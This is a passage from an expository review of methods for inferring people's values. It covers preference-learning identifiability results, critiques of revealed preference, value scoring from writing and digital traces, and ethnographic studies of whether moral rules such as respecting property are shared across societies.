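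The researchers tested the program in two environments with simulated people. In the first, 15 firefighters weighed professional practice against saving lives at all costs. On comparisons the program had not seen, it correctly predicted each firefighter's overall preference from their group about 97% of the time. The firefighters had five different sets of weights for these values, and the program found four or five groups. In the second, 28 drivers weighed reaching their destination against safety and comfort. The program's predictions were right about 91% of the time, but the drivers had fourteen different sets of weights and it found only four to six groups.

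The simulated people had fixed weights and added up their values, exactly as the program assumes. The results therefore show that the method can work when its assumptions hold, but not that it would work on real people. In some cases the program also found two groups whose different preferences would lead to identical behaviour, so no one could have told them apart by their behaviour alone.

### The same conduct with opposite goals

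Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this difficulty remains even for an observer who already knows what a person would do in every possible situation. They treat the person's behaviour as the joint result of goals and a "planner", which turns those goals into actions and includes all the person's biases. The observer has to infer both the goals and the planner from the behaviour.

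Take a woman who returns every wallet she finds. Each of these accounts fits everything she does:

1. She wants to return wallets, and she always picks the action that serves her goals best.
2. She wants to keep wallets, and she always picks the action that serves her goals worst.
3. She wants nothing at all, and she returns wallets out of fixed habit.

The same construction works for any conduct. The rational account assigns a reward of 1 to whatever she would do in each situation and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational account reverses both the rewards and the planner, and the two reversals cancel out. The account without goals sets every reward to zero and writes her whole conduct into the planner as a list of habits. Any goals will fit if the planner is strange enough. More observation cannot help, because the observer already knows everything she would do. Whatever the observer did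 to further her goals, the loss would be at least half the maximum possible under some set of goals compatible with her conduct.

Scientists normally reject absurd explanations by preferring the simplest one that fits the data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any account of the woman must contain enough information to reproduce her conduct, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of that conduct. Each of the three accounts above adds only a few lines to such a description, so each is about as short as an account can be.

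A realistic account would very probably be longer, because it must also specify her mistakes. In one well-known experiment, irrelevant numbers changed how much people were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include details like that, so a preference for simplicity favours the absurd accounts over the realistic one. Every realistic account also has a counterpart in which both the goals and the planner are reversed. The counterpart fits her choices equally well and is almost as simple, since the reversal adds very little to the program, but under it she would want the opposite of everything she actually wants.

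Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the three short accounts and the reversed twin for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue, but do not prove, that the realistic account is longer. Their main reason is that people from different cultures, and even the same person at different times, disagree about what is rational, so the right division into goals and mistakes must contain information that is not in the behaviour. This is plausible, but the case against simplicity doesn't depend on it, because the reversed twin is enough to show that simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

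To infer values from choices, researchers need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what goals people are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People make such assumptions whenever they judge one another, for example that others mostly do what serves their own ends, or that someone who swears after dropping a plate did not mean to drop it. Observation alone cannot establish these assumptions. Asking a person what she wants does not avoid the problem, because her answer is another action, and the researcher has to assume that she is trying to tell the truth.

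Researchers can safely assume that people don't consistently choose the opposite of what they value. The theorem matters more when two sensible assumptions lead to different conclusions. A man who smokes every day may value pleasure above health, or he may value health more and be unable to quit. Both explanations are plausible, but they rank the two values in opposite orders.

A researcher who uses the Boltzmann model will conclude that someone who smokes every day prefers to smoke, since the model treats mistakes as random and random mistakes do not recur every day. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work in which Owain Evans and colleagues estimated a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. This method improves on the Boltzmann model if the researcher has thought of the right biases.

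Small errors in the assumptions can also make the inferred goals very wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, calculated how far the inferred goals can be from the real ones when the researcher's model of the planner is slightly wrong. In the Boltzmann model, a mistake about β, the person's reliability, is harmless because it doesn't change the order in which the person ranks possible courses of action. But a mistake about where actions lead, or about the discount rate, which determines how much less a reward counts when it comes later, can make the inferred goals almost unrelated to the real ones, however small the mistake. These are worst cases, and researchers may be able to avoid some of them by ruling out implausible goals in advance. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust a ranking of values computed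 under only one set of assumptions.

### People who discount the future inconsistently

Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning usually assume that each further period of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same proportion. People who discount like this never switch their preference between two plans merely because time has passed. Real people often do, and their choices fit better with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward t steps away has a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + kt) for some constant k. This weight falls steeply at first and then more gently.

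Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards +30. With k = 1, someone deciding at home whether to join and exercise values the plan at

−1 − 16 ÷ 2 + 30 ÷ 3 = 1.

This beats doing nothing, which is worth 0. Once she has paid and has to start exercising, the rest of the plan is worth

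−16 + 30 ÷ 2 = −1,

so she would rather go home.

If she sticks to her original plan despite this change, she joins and exercises. If she doesn't foresee the change, she joins and then goes home. If she foresees it, she never joins. Her goals are the same in all three cases, but a researcher who observed only the third might well conclude that she does not care about her health.

Skalse and Abate prove that if a person discounts the future inconsistently, a researcher cannot infer from her behaviour what she would do if she took a steady view of the future. This holds even if the researcher has unlimited data and knows exactly how she discounts the future and deals with her changes of mind. In almost any environment, whatever her real goals are, a different set of goals would make her behave in exactly the same way but would lead a consistent person to behave differently. This limits the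 search for her deepest values, because what she would choose on a steady view is arguably better evidence of them than what she does in the moment. The proof does not show that the alternative goals are believable, however, so a researcher with good reasons to exclude them could still learn something from her behaviour.

### Beliefs, poverty, habit and missing options

Almost every record of choices reflects what people believe as well as what they value, and their beliefs may be wrong. Beck gives the case of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would make bad predictions. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, among others, has argued that preferences cannot simply be choices, because choices also depend on beliefs. This applies to moral choices too. Parents who refuse a vaccine because they think it is dangerous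 may care just as much about their child's health as parents who accept it.

Poverty limits what people can choose. A family that buys the cheapest eggs may care about the welfare of hens but be unable to afford eggs from hens that are treated better. Samuelson's method accounts for this fairly well when the researcher knows the family's income and the prices, because it does not treat options the family could not afford as rejected. Other constraints are less likely to appear in the records. For example, a mosque's attendance figures will not show whether a worker missed Friday prayers because he was afraid of losing his job.

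Recorded choices also can't show values that people had no chance to act on. If a village has only one school, researchers can't tell what parents want from education from where they send their children. A researcher who wrongly assumes that the parents had other options will be misled, because the parents will seem to have rejected those options. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues in which mistakes about the available options sometimes had catastrophic effects on the inferred goals.

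Habit can plausibly explain some actions without assuming that the person has a goal. A man who has gone to church every Sunday for forty years may no longer have any particular reason to go. A change in his circumstances can help show whether he does. If he moves to a new town and goes to some trouble to find a church there, habit is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Weakness of will can stop people from doing something they have good reason to do. As Armstrong and Mindermann note, someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

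Sen's best-known objection would remain even if the researcher could correct for all of this. In a 1977 passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he complains that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to represent his interests, his welfare, his idea of what should be done and what he actually does. Someone with no use for these distinctions, Sen writes, "must be a bit of a fool". A nurse may work an extra shift that she dreads because she thinks she ought to. A ranking inferred from her choice would put the shift first, even though it might be the worst option for her own interests.

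Hausman disagrees with Sen about what "preference" should mean. He takes preferences in economics to be total evaluations, which already reflect everything that matters to the person. On this view the nurse does prefer to work the shift, since her preference reflects her sense of duty as well as her tiredness and the overtime pay. But a researcher interested in her values wants to know how much duty contributed, and her preference alone does not show that.

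### A defence of revealed preference

Some philosophers think critics have dismissed revealed preference too quickly. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) concedes that economists need to know something about people's beliefs, but only to describe the options correctly. On this view, Sam chose a spoonful of what he took to be avocado. Beck discusses another of Thoma's examples, a woman who drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste and tea the next to stay calm for an important meeting. Her choices look inconsistent if the options are "coffee" and "tea", but not if one of them is "tea before an important meeting". Once the economist has described the options in enough detail, a preference is just a pattern in what people choose, and the economist needs no theory of their motives.

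Critics also object that if preferring tea is the same as choosing it, a person's preference for tea can't explain why they chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can work by unifying many separate choices, even if it doesn't identify a cause. For example, a single ranking can account for a year of someone's shopping.

Beck objects to Thoma's rule for describing options, which is to include a feature whenever the person would choose differently if they believed it was absent. The meeting affects the woman's choice because she wants to stay calm, so Beck argues that an economist who follows the rule is using information about her motives and calling it part of the option's description. This objection is not decisive, since an economist could find out by trial and error that meetings affect her choices without knowing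 why.

Thoma may well be right about economics, where the aim is often to predict what people will buy. But the defence offers little to someone who studies values, because it depends on making no claim about why people choose as they do. Suppose an economist had observed the woman only on days without an important meeting. A ranking that always put coffee above tea would fit all her choices on those days. As Beck points out, it would still be wrong about how she decides, and it would predict the wrong drink on the first morning she had an important meeting.

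## Inferring values from writing and digital traces

The main difficulty in interpreting choices is finding the reasons behind them, and writing can help. A donation record does not include the donor's reasons, but the donor may have explained them in a message to a friend or a post online. To infer values from writing, researchers collect posts, stories or chat logs and turn them into numbers called features, such as how often each word appears. They convert the features into a score for each value, then check the scores against other evidence, usually a questionnaire. The same steps work for records with no writing, such as a list of the websites someone visited.

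Researchers can infer values from writing and digital traces by counting words from a fixed list, training a model on data from people who also filled in a questionnaire, or having a language model label each passage.

### Counting words

*Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* (Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues, 2020) presents a word list for the ten Schwartz values. The candidate words came from Schwartz's questionnaires, lists of synonyms and the 20,000 most common words online. At least two experts assigned each word to a single value or rejected it, which left 2,570 words. The researchers then kept the 1,068 words that tended to occur in the same texts as other words for the same value in at least two of four collections of fiction, blogs and essays.

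If 12 of a writer's 1,000 words are on the security list, the raw score for security is 1.2%. Ponizovskiy and colleagues adjust this for how often the writer uses value words of any kind, much as centring adjusts ratings. They count both "safe" and "dangerous" towards security because they assume people refer more often to what matters to them, whether they have it or fear losing it. The method needs only text, so it can also score old newspapers and speeches whose authors can no longer answer questions.

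Value scores inferred from writing agree only weakly with what people report about themselves. In essays that 767 people wrote about their values and their past week, scores for seven of the ten values correlated with Schwartz Value Survey scores for the same value, at 0.12 to 0.31. In Facebook posts by 1,339 people, six did, at 0.10 to 0.16. A correlation of 0.2 means one score accounts for 4% of the variation in the other. Scores for power, security and conformity did not correlate with their survey scores in either group. In the essays, writing about benevolence correlated more strongly with valuing conformity than with valuing benevolence, perhaps because people who want to fit in say what others approve of.

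Ponizovskiy and colleagues also compared the full ranking of each person's values in their text with the ranking from their survey. Much of the match arose because people tend to have similar priorities. With that shared part removed, the average correlation was 0.20 for the essays and 0.10 for Facebook. Judgements by close acquaintances matched the survey much more closely, with an equivalent figure of 0.66 in a study by Dobewall and colleagues that they cite.

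Word counts don't capture how a word is used in its sentence. In American party platforms from 1960 to 2016, Republicans used more self-direction words than Democrats, although in surveys people on the left, if anyone, value self-direction more. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that Republicans may use words like "freedom" and "liberty" to defend existing arrangements, for example on gun ownership. Taking account of words such as "not" and "very" didn't improve the scores, and in the essays their average correlation with the survey fell slightly, from 0.16 to 0.14.

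Researchers can also derive the categories from the text itself. In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) asked people to write about their values and their behaviour, for at least six minutes each. Software then grouped words that tended to appear in the same essays, producing 16 themes for values, such as faith, work and honesty, and 27 for behaviour, such as chores and gaming. A person's score for a theme is the share of their words that belong to it.

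One example in the paper suggests that such a score may rest on little evidence. A participant called Z scored 4.76% for work, compared with an average of 1.10%. Z's essay is 84 words long, so the score comes from four words. They appear to be "work", "hard" and two uses of "best", one of them in the phrase "hoping for the best".

The value themes, like the word list, correlated only weakly with the survey. Boyd and colleagues take this as evidence against the survey, because the themes were related to more of the behaviour people reported. Of the 27 behaviour themes, 14 had a correlation of 0.1 or more with at least one value theme, but only 6 had one that strong with any survey score. The researchers then applied the value themes to posts by 130,828 Facebook users, 1,260 of whom had taken the survey. The themes were again related to far more of the topics people posted about than the survey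 scores were.

The Facebook comparison is biased against the survey, because the value scores and the topics come from the same posts. Boyd and colleagues removed words that appeared in both sets of themes, but someone who writes "church" will often write "worship" too. The first study has a milder form of this problem, because each person wrote both essays, and a parent is likely to mention children in each. There were also sixteen themes and only ten survey scores, so the themes had more chances to match something. In the first study's favour, people's accounts of their week agreed closely with their answers to direct questions about recent behaviour. Still, the two studies are weak evidence that writing predicts conduct better than a survey does.

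People tell life stories partly to explain who they are, which might make these stories a more promising source. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Extracting Values in Autobiographical Narratives*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2022) applied the word list to writing by three groups of New Zealand students, who also answered the portrait questionnaire. One group described a positive experience and a great challenge, another described the seven most central memories of their lives, and the third made up stories about ambiguous pictures, a task psychologists have long used to look for motives that people may not report. The table gives the average correlation between a value's text score and its questionnaire score.

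| Source | Writing | People | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponizovskiy and colleagues | Essays on values and the past week | 767 | 0.16 |
| Ponizovskiy and colleagues | Facebook posts | 1,339 | 0.07 |
| Fischer and colleagues | Two life stories | 106 | 0.07 |
| Fischer and colleagues | Seven central memories | 152 | 0.12 |
| Fischer and colleagues | Stories about pictures | 150 | 0.01 |

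In all three student groups, benevolence ranked first in both the writing and the questionnaire. Achievement came second or third in the writing but fifth or sixth in the questionnaire. Fischer and colleagues point out that life stories are often about overcoming obstacles, so the students may have written about achievement because of the kind of story they were telling.

The agreement on benevolence is weak evidence, because word counts are a poor way to rank one value against another. The list has 140 words for self-direction and only 85 for security, and some words are much more common than others. If everyday English has many common words for caring about friends and family, benevolence will rank high in almost any personal story. Word counts can suggest that one writer cares more about security than another does, but not that either cares more about benevolence than about security.

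Translating a word list can change what it measures. For a Chinese version, Chen and Ye (2025), in *From Affect to Values*, had the language model GPT-4 suggest up to five equivalents for each English word, and a human translator corrected its suggestions. Ten native speakers rated how well each of the 1,938 remaining words fitted its value. Chen and Ye kept the 1,033 with above-average ratings and then added more Chinese words. They had dropped words with undesirable meanings, such as "violence", reasoning that values are desirable goals. The English list includes words for danger, so a frightened writer might score high on security in English but not in Chinese.

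Chen and Ye report meaningful correlations between the Chinese word scores and self-reported values among 230 people. They also scored posts by 14,020 social media users during the COVID-19 pandemic. Overall, people with more positive feelings tended to prioritise openness to change and self-transcendence, which Chen and Ye take as a sign that feelings help shape values. But in the social media study they measured both feelings and values by counting words, and a cheerful person may write more about friends and new experiences without having changed what they value.

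### Training a model on questionnaire answers

A word list depends on experts' judgements about which words express a value. A trained model doesn't need these judgements, because it finds patterns in data from people whose questionnaire answers the researcher already has. In *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours*, Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues (2017) recruited 7,633 Americans, who answered questionnaires on the Schwartz values and the moral foundations and let the researchers log a month of their web browsing or phone use. The logs recorded which websites and apps people used, but not which pages they read.

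For each value, the researchers split participants at the median into a high and a low group. They trained a program on four fifths of the participants, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until everyone had been in a test group once. They measured accuracy as the chance that the program would give a random person from the high group a higher score than a random person from the low group. Guessing would give 50% and a perfect model 100%.

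The figure was about 60% for the Schwartz values, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2. For the moral foundations, it ranged from 58% for fairness to 67% for purity. It reached 90% for gender, so the logs contained a lot of information about people, but much less about their values.

Using Bible apps was one of the best predictors of a high score for purity, and visiting an animal rescue site was one of the best for care. These links make sense, but they suggest that the model relies partly on stereotypes. It estimates how people with similar habits usually answer, so it will tend to be wrong about a devout Christian who cares little about purity.

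Models trained on writing have done about as well. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2014) used the 1,000 most recent Reddit contributions from each of 799 people. Ponizovskiy and colleagues report that the words explained 14% to 18% of the variation in questionnaire scores, but Kalimeri and colleagues report that the models reached only 56% to 61% when telling high scorers from low ones. I suspect the first result sounds better partly because a model with many word categories can fit chance patterns in a sample.

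### Having a language model read the text

A language model can consider the whole sentence, so it may be able to tell whether someone mentions freedom as a reason to change a law or to keep it. In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking a model which moral concerns or values were expressed in passages that people had already labelled, from sources such as tweets, news and arguments. Asking about all the concerns and values together worked much better than asking about one at a time. On Reddit comments, the score for detecting authority rose from 0.21 to 0.43, where 1 would mean no missed cases and no false alarms. Researchers therefore need to test their instructions to a model as carefully as they would test a survey question.

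Agreement with human labels is an imperfect test of accuracy, because some of the remaining disagreements do not look like the model's mistakes. One passage was an argument for banning homeschooling because it denies children life skills and contact with their peers. The human labellers marked it as expressing tradition, but the model did not. In another case, only the model marked "People should be free to choose their preferred relationships" as being about liberty.

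In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) trained smaller language models on labelled passages and used them to study 11,616 Reddit forums. One model estimated whether a post was relevant to a value, and another whether the post was for or against it. Both are necessary because the forums where tradition came up most included one for atheists and one where people ask priests questions, so relevance alone doesn't show whether a forum supports a value. The forums for vegans and for opponents of the monarchy were strongly against conformity. Forums for conservative American states tended to express more traditional values.

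When three people ranked posts by their relevance to a value, their rankings correlated with one another at 0.63 on average, and the model's ranking correlated with their combined ranking at 0.51. Borenstein and colleagues state that the results describe communities, not their individual members. Someone who rejects convention in a vegan forum may be conventional at work.

People also show different values to different friends and relatives. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) analysed 79 chat logs that 18 people had exported from services such as WhatsApp and Slack. Their program split each log into separate conversations wherever two hours had passed without a message. For each conversation, a language model rated the person on each of the ten Schwartz values, from 1 (the opposite of the value) to 5 (a strong demonstration of it), or recorded "no data" if there was no evidence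 about that value. The program then combined the ratings into a profile for each relationship, giving more weight to the more revealing conversations.

To test whether the profiles differed, the researchers held back some conversations and had a program use only the value ratings to guess which contact each conversation was with. The odds of a correct guess were twice those expected by chance. With four possible contacts, that would mean a success rate of 40% instead of 25%. Before seeing any results, participants had written down how they thought their values differed between relationships, and the program's findings tended to match what they had written.

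Some of the difference may come from the topic of conversation. One user expressed achievement values more with an academic advisor than with friends or family, but people mostly talk to their advisors about work. Koo and colleagues do not treat any one profile as more authentic than the others. This is reasonable, but it makes it hard to rank a person's values overall, because any average depends on which chats they export. A value that appeared in every relationship would be more likely to be a deep one, although politeness might appear everywhere just because conversation requires it.

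### When writing and questionnaires disagree

When a person's writing and questionnaire answers suggest different values, the disagreement does not show which source is wrong. Suppose a man's posts are full of appeals for charity, but he rates benevolence low on a questionnaire. He may be posting to impress people, or he may be too modest to give himself a high rating. Nobody has a "ground truth" for values, meaning a set of correct answers against which researchers can test a measure.

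Noise accounts for some of the disagreement. Even if text scores and questionnaires measured exactly the same thing, the correlation between them would be only

√(reliability of the text score × reliability of the questionnaire),

where reliability is how well a measure correlates with a repeat of itself. Ponizovskiy and colleagues scored 1,235 bloggers in two successive years, and the adjusted scores correlated at 0.32 on average. If the questionnaire's reliability is 0.7, the highest correlation to expect is √(0.32 × 0.7), or about 0.47. The averages in the table above run from 0.01 to 0.16. The bloggers' figure is only a rough guide to other kinds of writing, but the gap is large enough that the two methods probably measure partly different things.

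Researchers cannot use a model trained on questionnaire answers to determine whether questionnaires or digital traces measure values more accurately. If people who exaggerate their benevolence also share many charity appeals, the model will treat sharing appeals as a sign of benevolence. Researchers will then count it as a success when the model predicts the exaggerated answers, and would count an accurate low score for an exaggerator as an error. Random errors in the answers mostly cancel out, but biases that correlate with people's writing or browsing do not.

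Word lists and untrained language models do not have this problem, so their agreement with a questionnaire is more informative, though usually weak. Fischer and colleagues question whether text scores need to match self-reports, since writing is a form of behaviour and a habit of agreeing with every item cannot distort it. They still use the questionnaire because they lack a better check. More independent evidence could come from conduct that neither the text nor the questionnaire describes, from people who know the writer well, or from the writers themselves. In *AI and My Values* (2026), writers judged profiles of themselves drawn from chats and from a survey.

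### What people leave out

All of these methods work best when people write about what matters to them, but people have little reason to mention a value that nobody around them questions. A family that has never doubted its religion may write less about faith than one that argues about it. Borenstein and colleagues could not test their models on randomly chosen posts, because so few would have expressed any value. In early trials of *Value Faces*, language models without the "no data" option gave low ratings to values that had not come up. This is a serious weakness for research on fundamental values, because the values everyone shares may be the ones people mention least.

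People also adjust what they write to suit their readers. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggest that their text-based scores for power did not match the survey partly because wanting power looks bad in public. They also found that women used fewer universalism words than men, although women usually rate universalism higher in surveys. They speculate that debates about society are less welcoming to women. If so, the word counts partly measure how free people feel to join those debates. Kalimeri and colleagues' participants were not browsing for an audience, but they knew that researchers were recording them and may have avoided some sites.

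The people who leave these records are not representative of humanity as a whole. In Boyd and colleagues' study, the Facebook users who gave their age were 25 on average, and the researchers excluded anyone who had written fewer than 200 words. Kalimeri and colleagues' sample resembled the American population in many ways, but only 3.4% were aged 18 to 24, compared with 13% of American adults.

Platform rewards such as upvotes can further distort estimates of users' values. Borenstein and colleagues kept only posts and comments with at least ten upvotes (votes of approval from other users) to avoid low-quality text. This makes sense for studying what a community approves of, but it leaves out members whose views were unpopular. Users who learn which posts win approval may also write more of them, whatever they privately think.

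Language models may be biased towards certain values. *Whose Values?* (2025) cites an experiment in which Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha had language models rewrite comments from homophobic and Islamophobic threads. Human labellers found more benevolence and universalism in the rewrites, and less of the conservative values. A model with this bias might also overestimate the benevolence in texts it labels, though the experiment did not test that. The more immediate problem is that many people now use such models to polish their writing, so some of the benevolence in a recent post may have come from the model.

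## What ethnographic records show about shared moral rules

Digital traces come mostly from people who spend time online, which leaves out most of the societies that have ever existed. Anthropologists have described hundreds of other societies in books called ethnographies, often after living with the people for a year or more. These books record what people praised and condemned, and researchers use them to look for shared moral rules.

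### The argument from universality

If two societies that never had contact both condemn theft, neither learned the rule from the other. Finding the same rule in dozens of unconnected societies would suggest that it comes from something all humans share, and that people would probably reinvent it if they lost it. *How “moral” are the principles of biomedical ethics?* makes a version of this argument, that widely shared values rest on evolved psychological processes. The rule need not be identical everywhere. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* describes a universal as something that appears in most cultures in a similar way, with limited and predictable variation.

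Societies can also share a rule because they descend from the same earlier society, because one copied it from another, or because they live in similar circumstances. Anthropologists call the first two possibilities Galton's problem. The Kurds, the Somali, the Hausa and the Libyan Bedouin are all largely Muslim, for example, and Islam teaches respect for parents. If all four peoples praise it, they may amount to something closer to one observation than four. A standard formula gives a rough idea of the damage. If n societies fall into equal groups of m, and societies in the same group resemble each other with a correlation of r, they carry about as much information as

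n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent societies. With 60 societies in six regions of ten and a correlation of 0.3, that is only about 16.

These explanations have different implications for how fundamental a rule is. A rule that many societies kept from a distant common ancestor has proved durable, even if no society reinvented it, while one that missionaries brought a century ago has not. A rule that suits common circumstances, such as sharing meat that nobody can store, may last only as long as the circumstances do.

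### Sixty societies

The philosopher John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every moral principle is condemned by whole societies somewhere. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for such condemnation to test morality-as-cooperation, the theory that people everywhere approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour.

The researchers took a random sample of 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies. They drew the sample from six regions to reduce Galton's problem. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for over a year and knew the language. The researchers collected every paragraph that the archive's staff had indexed under ethics or norms, and searched for others by keyword. This gave them 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources, published between 1704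 and 2009.

Two of the researchers read each paragraph and decided whether it showed people judging any of the seven behaviours good or bad. Calling a behaviour a duty counted as approval, as did calling its neglect shameful or merely using the phrase "family loyalty". A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs the first two had found relevant. The two sets of codes matched on 87% of decisions, but most of these were easy decisions that a behaviour was absent. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.58 overall, 0.75 for property and 0.14 for fairness. The three coders then discussed their differences until they agreed.

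They ended up with 962 moral judgements, of which 961 were favourable.

| Behaviour | Favourable passages | Societies with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 (90%) |
| Helping kin | 214 | 47 (78%) |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 (73%) |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 43 (72%) |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 (58%) |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 (53%) |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 (15%) |

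The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of others. Seven other passages about Chuuk describe respect for property as good.

Curry and colleagues conclude that Locke was wrong, at least about these seven behaviours. They found approval of each one about equally often in all six regions, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes from one region's history. But they had only about ten societies per region, so they could have missed sizeable differences between regions.

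The absence of condemnation is also stronger evidence for behaviours recorded in more societies. If a share x of all societies condemned a behaviour, the chance that n randomly chosen societies would include none of them is (1 − x)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when x is about 5% for property, which has data from 54 societies, and when x is about 28% for fairness, which has data from nine. The data are therefore compatible with a quarter of societies condemning the division of disputed resources, though that seems unlikely.

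### A word count for 256 societies

Coding by hand is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry used word lists to cover the rest of the archive in their paper *Moral universals* (2024). They and five colleagues who knew the theory suggested words for keeping and breaking each of the seven rules. They then added related words from WordNet, a database of English, and removed the irrelevant ones. For each of the 9,653 paragraphs indexed under ethics, they calculated the percentage of words that belonged to each list. The paragraphs covered 256 societies, including the original 60.

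Alfano and colleagues checked the word lists against the earlier hand coding of 2,436 paragraphs. The lists matched the hand coding about 80% of the time, which is weak evidence of accuracy because most paragraphs did not mention a given value. The human coders had found approval of helping family in only 138 paragraphs, so a program that always answered "no" for family would have been right 94% of the time. The family word list flagged 579 paragraphs, 110 of them correctly. Agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.08 for fairness to 0.25 for family.

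As a result, the lists overestimated how many of the original 60 societies held six of the seven values. The error was largest for fairness, which the lists detected in 58% of these societies and the human coders in 15%. Property was the exception, at 85% with the lists and 90% by hand. Alfano and colleagues argue that the lists exaggerate by about the same amount everywhere, so the seven values are probably about as common in the 196 new societies as in the first 60. But the lists detected each value less often in the new societies. Reciprocity, for example, fell from 88% to 69%. Thinner records might explain this, or the values might be less common there. The researchers acknowledge that their method, like other word counts, cannot distinguish praise from criticism. It therefore adds little to the evidence that people approve of the seven behaviours.

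It does allow comparisons between regions and ways of life. Words for heroism made up 0.91% of the average paragraph about European societies and 0.27% of the average paragraph about North American ones. Words for family made up 1.26% of the average paragraph about intensive farmers and 0.61% of the average paragraph about herders. Alfano and colleagues call such differences small because region accounted for less than 6% of the variation between paragraphs, and way of life for about 2% at most. This understates the differences somewhat, because single paragraphs vary enormously and most contain no words from a given list, so even a threefold difference between regions explains little of the total variation.

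### What a passage can show

Curry and colleagues could record only whether a passage showed approval of a value. A passage that praises courage, for example, shows that an ethnographer noted the praise, but not whether courage outranked anything else. They had the impression that societies ranked the seven values differently. Some put family above the group and others did the reverse, and some required revenge while others cared more about keeping the peace. Eighteen passages described a conflict between two of the values, and half of these conflicts were between family and group.

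Even one tradition can contain opposite rankings of values. The philosopher David Wong, in a comment published with the study, contrasts Confucius, who held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, with the later Confucian Xunzi, who told sons to follow righteousness over their fathers. Both could value family and justice but disagree about which comes first. The number of societies in which a value appears does not measure its rank either. There are many ways to help kin, but the coders accepted only a few kinds of behaviour as dividing a disputed resource, which probably helps explain why fairness came last.

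Ethnographers also choose what to write down. One reported that the Navajo insist on repaying every debt and favour, and another that they have no idea of a moral obligation to reciprocate. A researcher who read only one of these books would reach a wrong, or at least incomplete, conclusion. Both ethnographers also described the Navajo as a whole, which hides any disagreement between old and young or rich and poor.

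Rules that everyone takes for granted may rarely appear in ethnographic records, just as in online writing. A survey by Thornhill, cited by Curry and colleagues, found explicit prohibitions of incest in only 33 of 129 societies, but the other 96 presumably objected to it too. Words about property were rarest in the paragraphs on commercial economies, even though property probably matters a great deal there. Curry and colleagues conclude that their figures are probably too low, and point out that societies with more paragraphs in the archive showed more of the seven values. The correlation was 0.43, so the number of paragraphs accounts for only about 18% of the variation, and many of the gaps must have some other cause.

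The vocabulary of ethnographies may also hide condemnation. "Brave", "loyal" and "fair" already express approval in English. If a people despised risking one's life in battle, an ethnographer would probably describe the conduct as reckless, and a coder looking for disapproval of bravery might miss it. The search terms for bravery included "hero", "gallant" and "valour", along with "coward" and "shame". A better test would start from neutral descriptions of what people did.

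Indifference is even harder to find. Curry and colleagues did not code for it, but they say they saw none and would have noticed it. The larger archive contains a likely case. An ethnographer wrote that the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, have no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity, and regard healers as their heroes.

Agreement also shrinks as the rule becomes more specific. For property, coders were instructed to look for passages against stealing "from your group at least", and the Bedouin were proud of taking an enemy's cattle. "Do not steal from your own people" is therefore a much better candidate for a universal rule than "do not steal". Curry and colleagues note that societies also varied widely in who could own what, including whether people could own each other. They counted revenge as a form of reciprocity, but cite earlier research in which vengeance by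 kin was legitimate in only 90 of 168 societies.

### Whether the theory shaped the findings

Researchers who look only for seven values can miss others. *Morality through the lens of Confucian heritage countries* criticises psychologists for using their theories to look for common patterns and so paying less attention to local moral ideas. This criticism does not affect the main result of the 60-society study, because any of the seven behaviours could have turned out to be widely condemned. But the study cannot show that the seven make up all of morality, or its most important part. Curry and colleagues also found rules in the ethnographies about honesty, hard work, chastity, hospitality and duties to gods and ancestors, none of which had its own category.

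Several critics doubt that cooperation can explain such rules. The psychologist Paul Bloom, commenting on the study, said that people everywhere care about sex and the treatment of corpses, and that a man caught having sex with a pig outrages people, but not because he is a bad cooperator. He also suspected that hitting someone without cause is a more basic wrong than cowardice or disrespect for property. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* faults the theory for neglecting disgust. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban gave the counterexample of India's prohibition on killing cows, which they say has starved both people and cattle.

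In their reply, Curry and colleagues argue that people condemn harm only when it is uncooperative, since they approve of harm done as punishment or in self-defence. They suggest that sexual morality may consist largely of rules for cooperation about sex, since infidelity, for example, breaks an exchange and marriage is a kind of teamwork. They also suggest that people may protect cows because they see the animals as family, as symbols of the group or as deserving gratitude.

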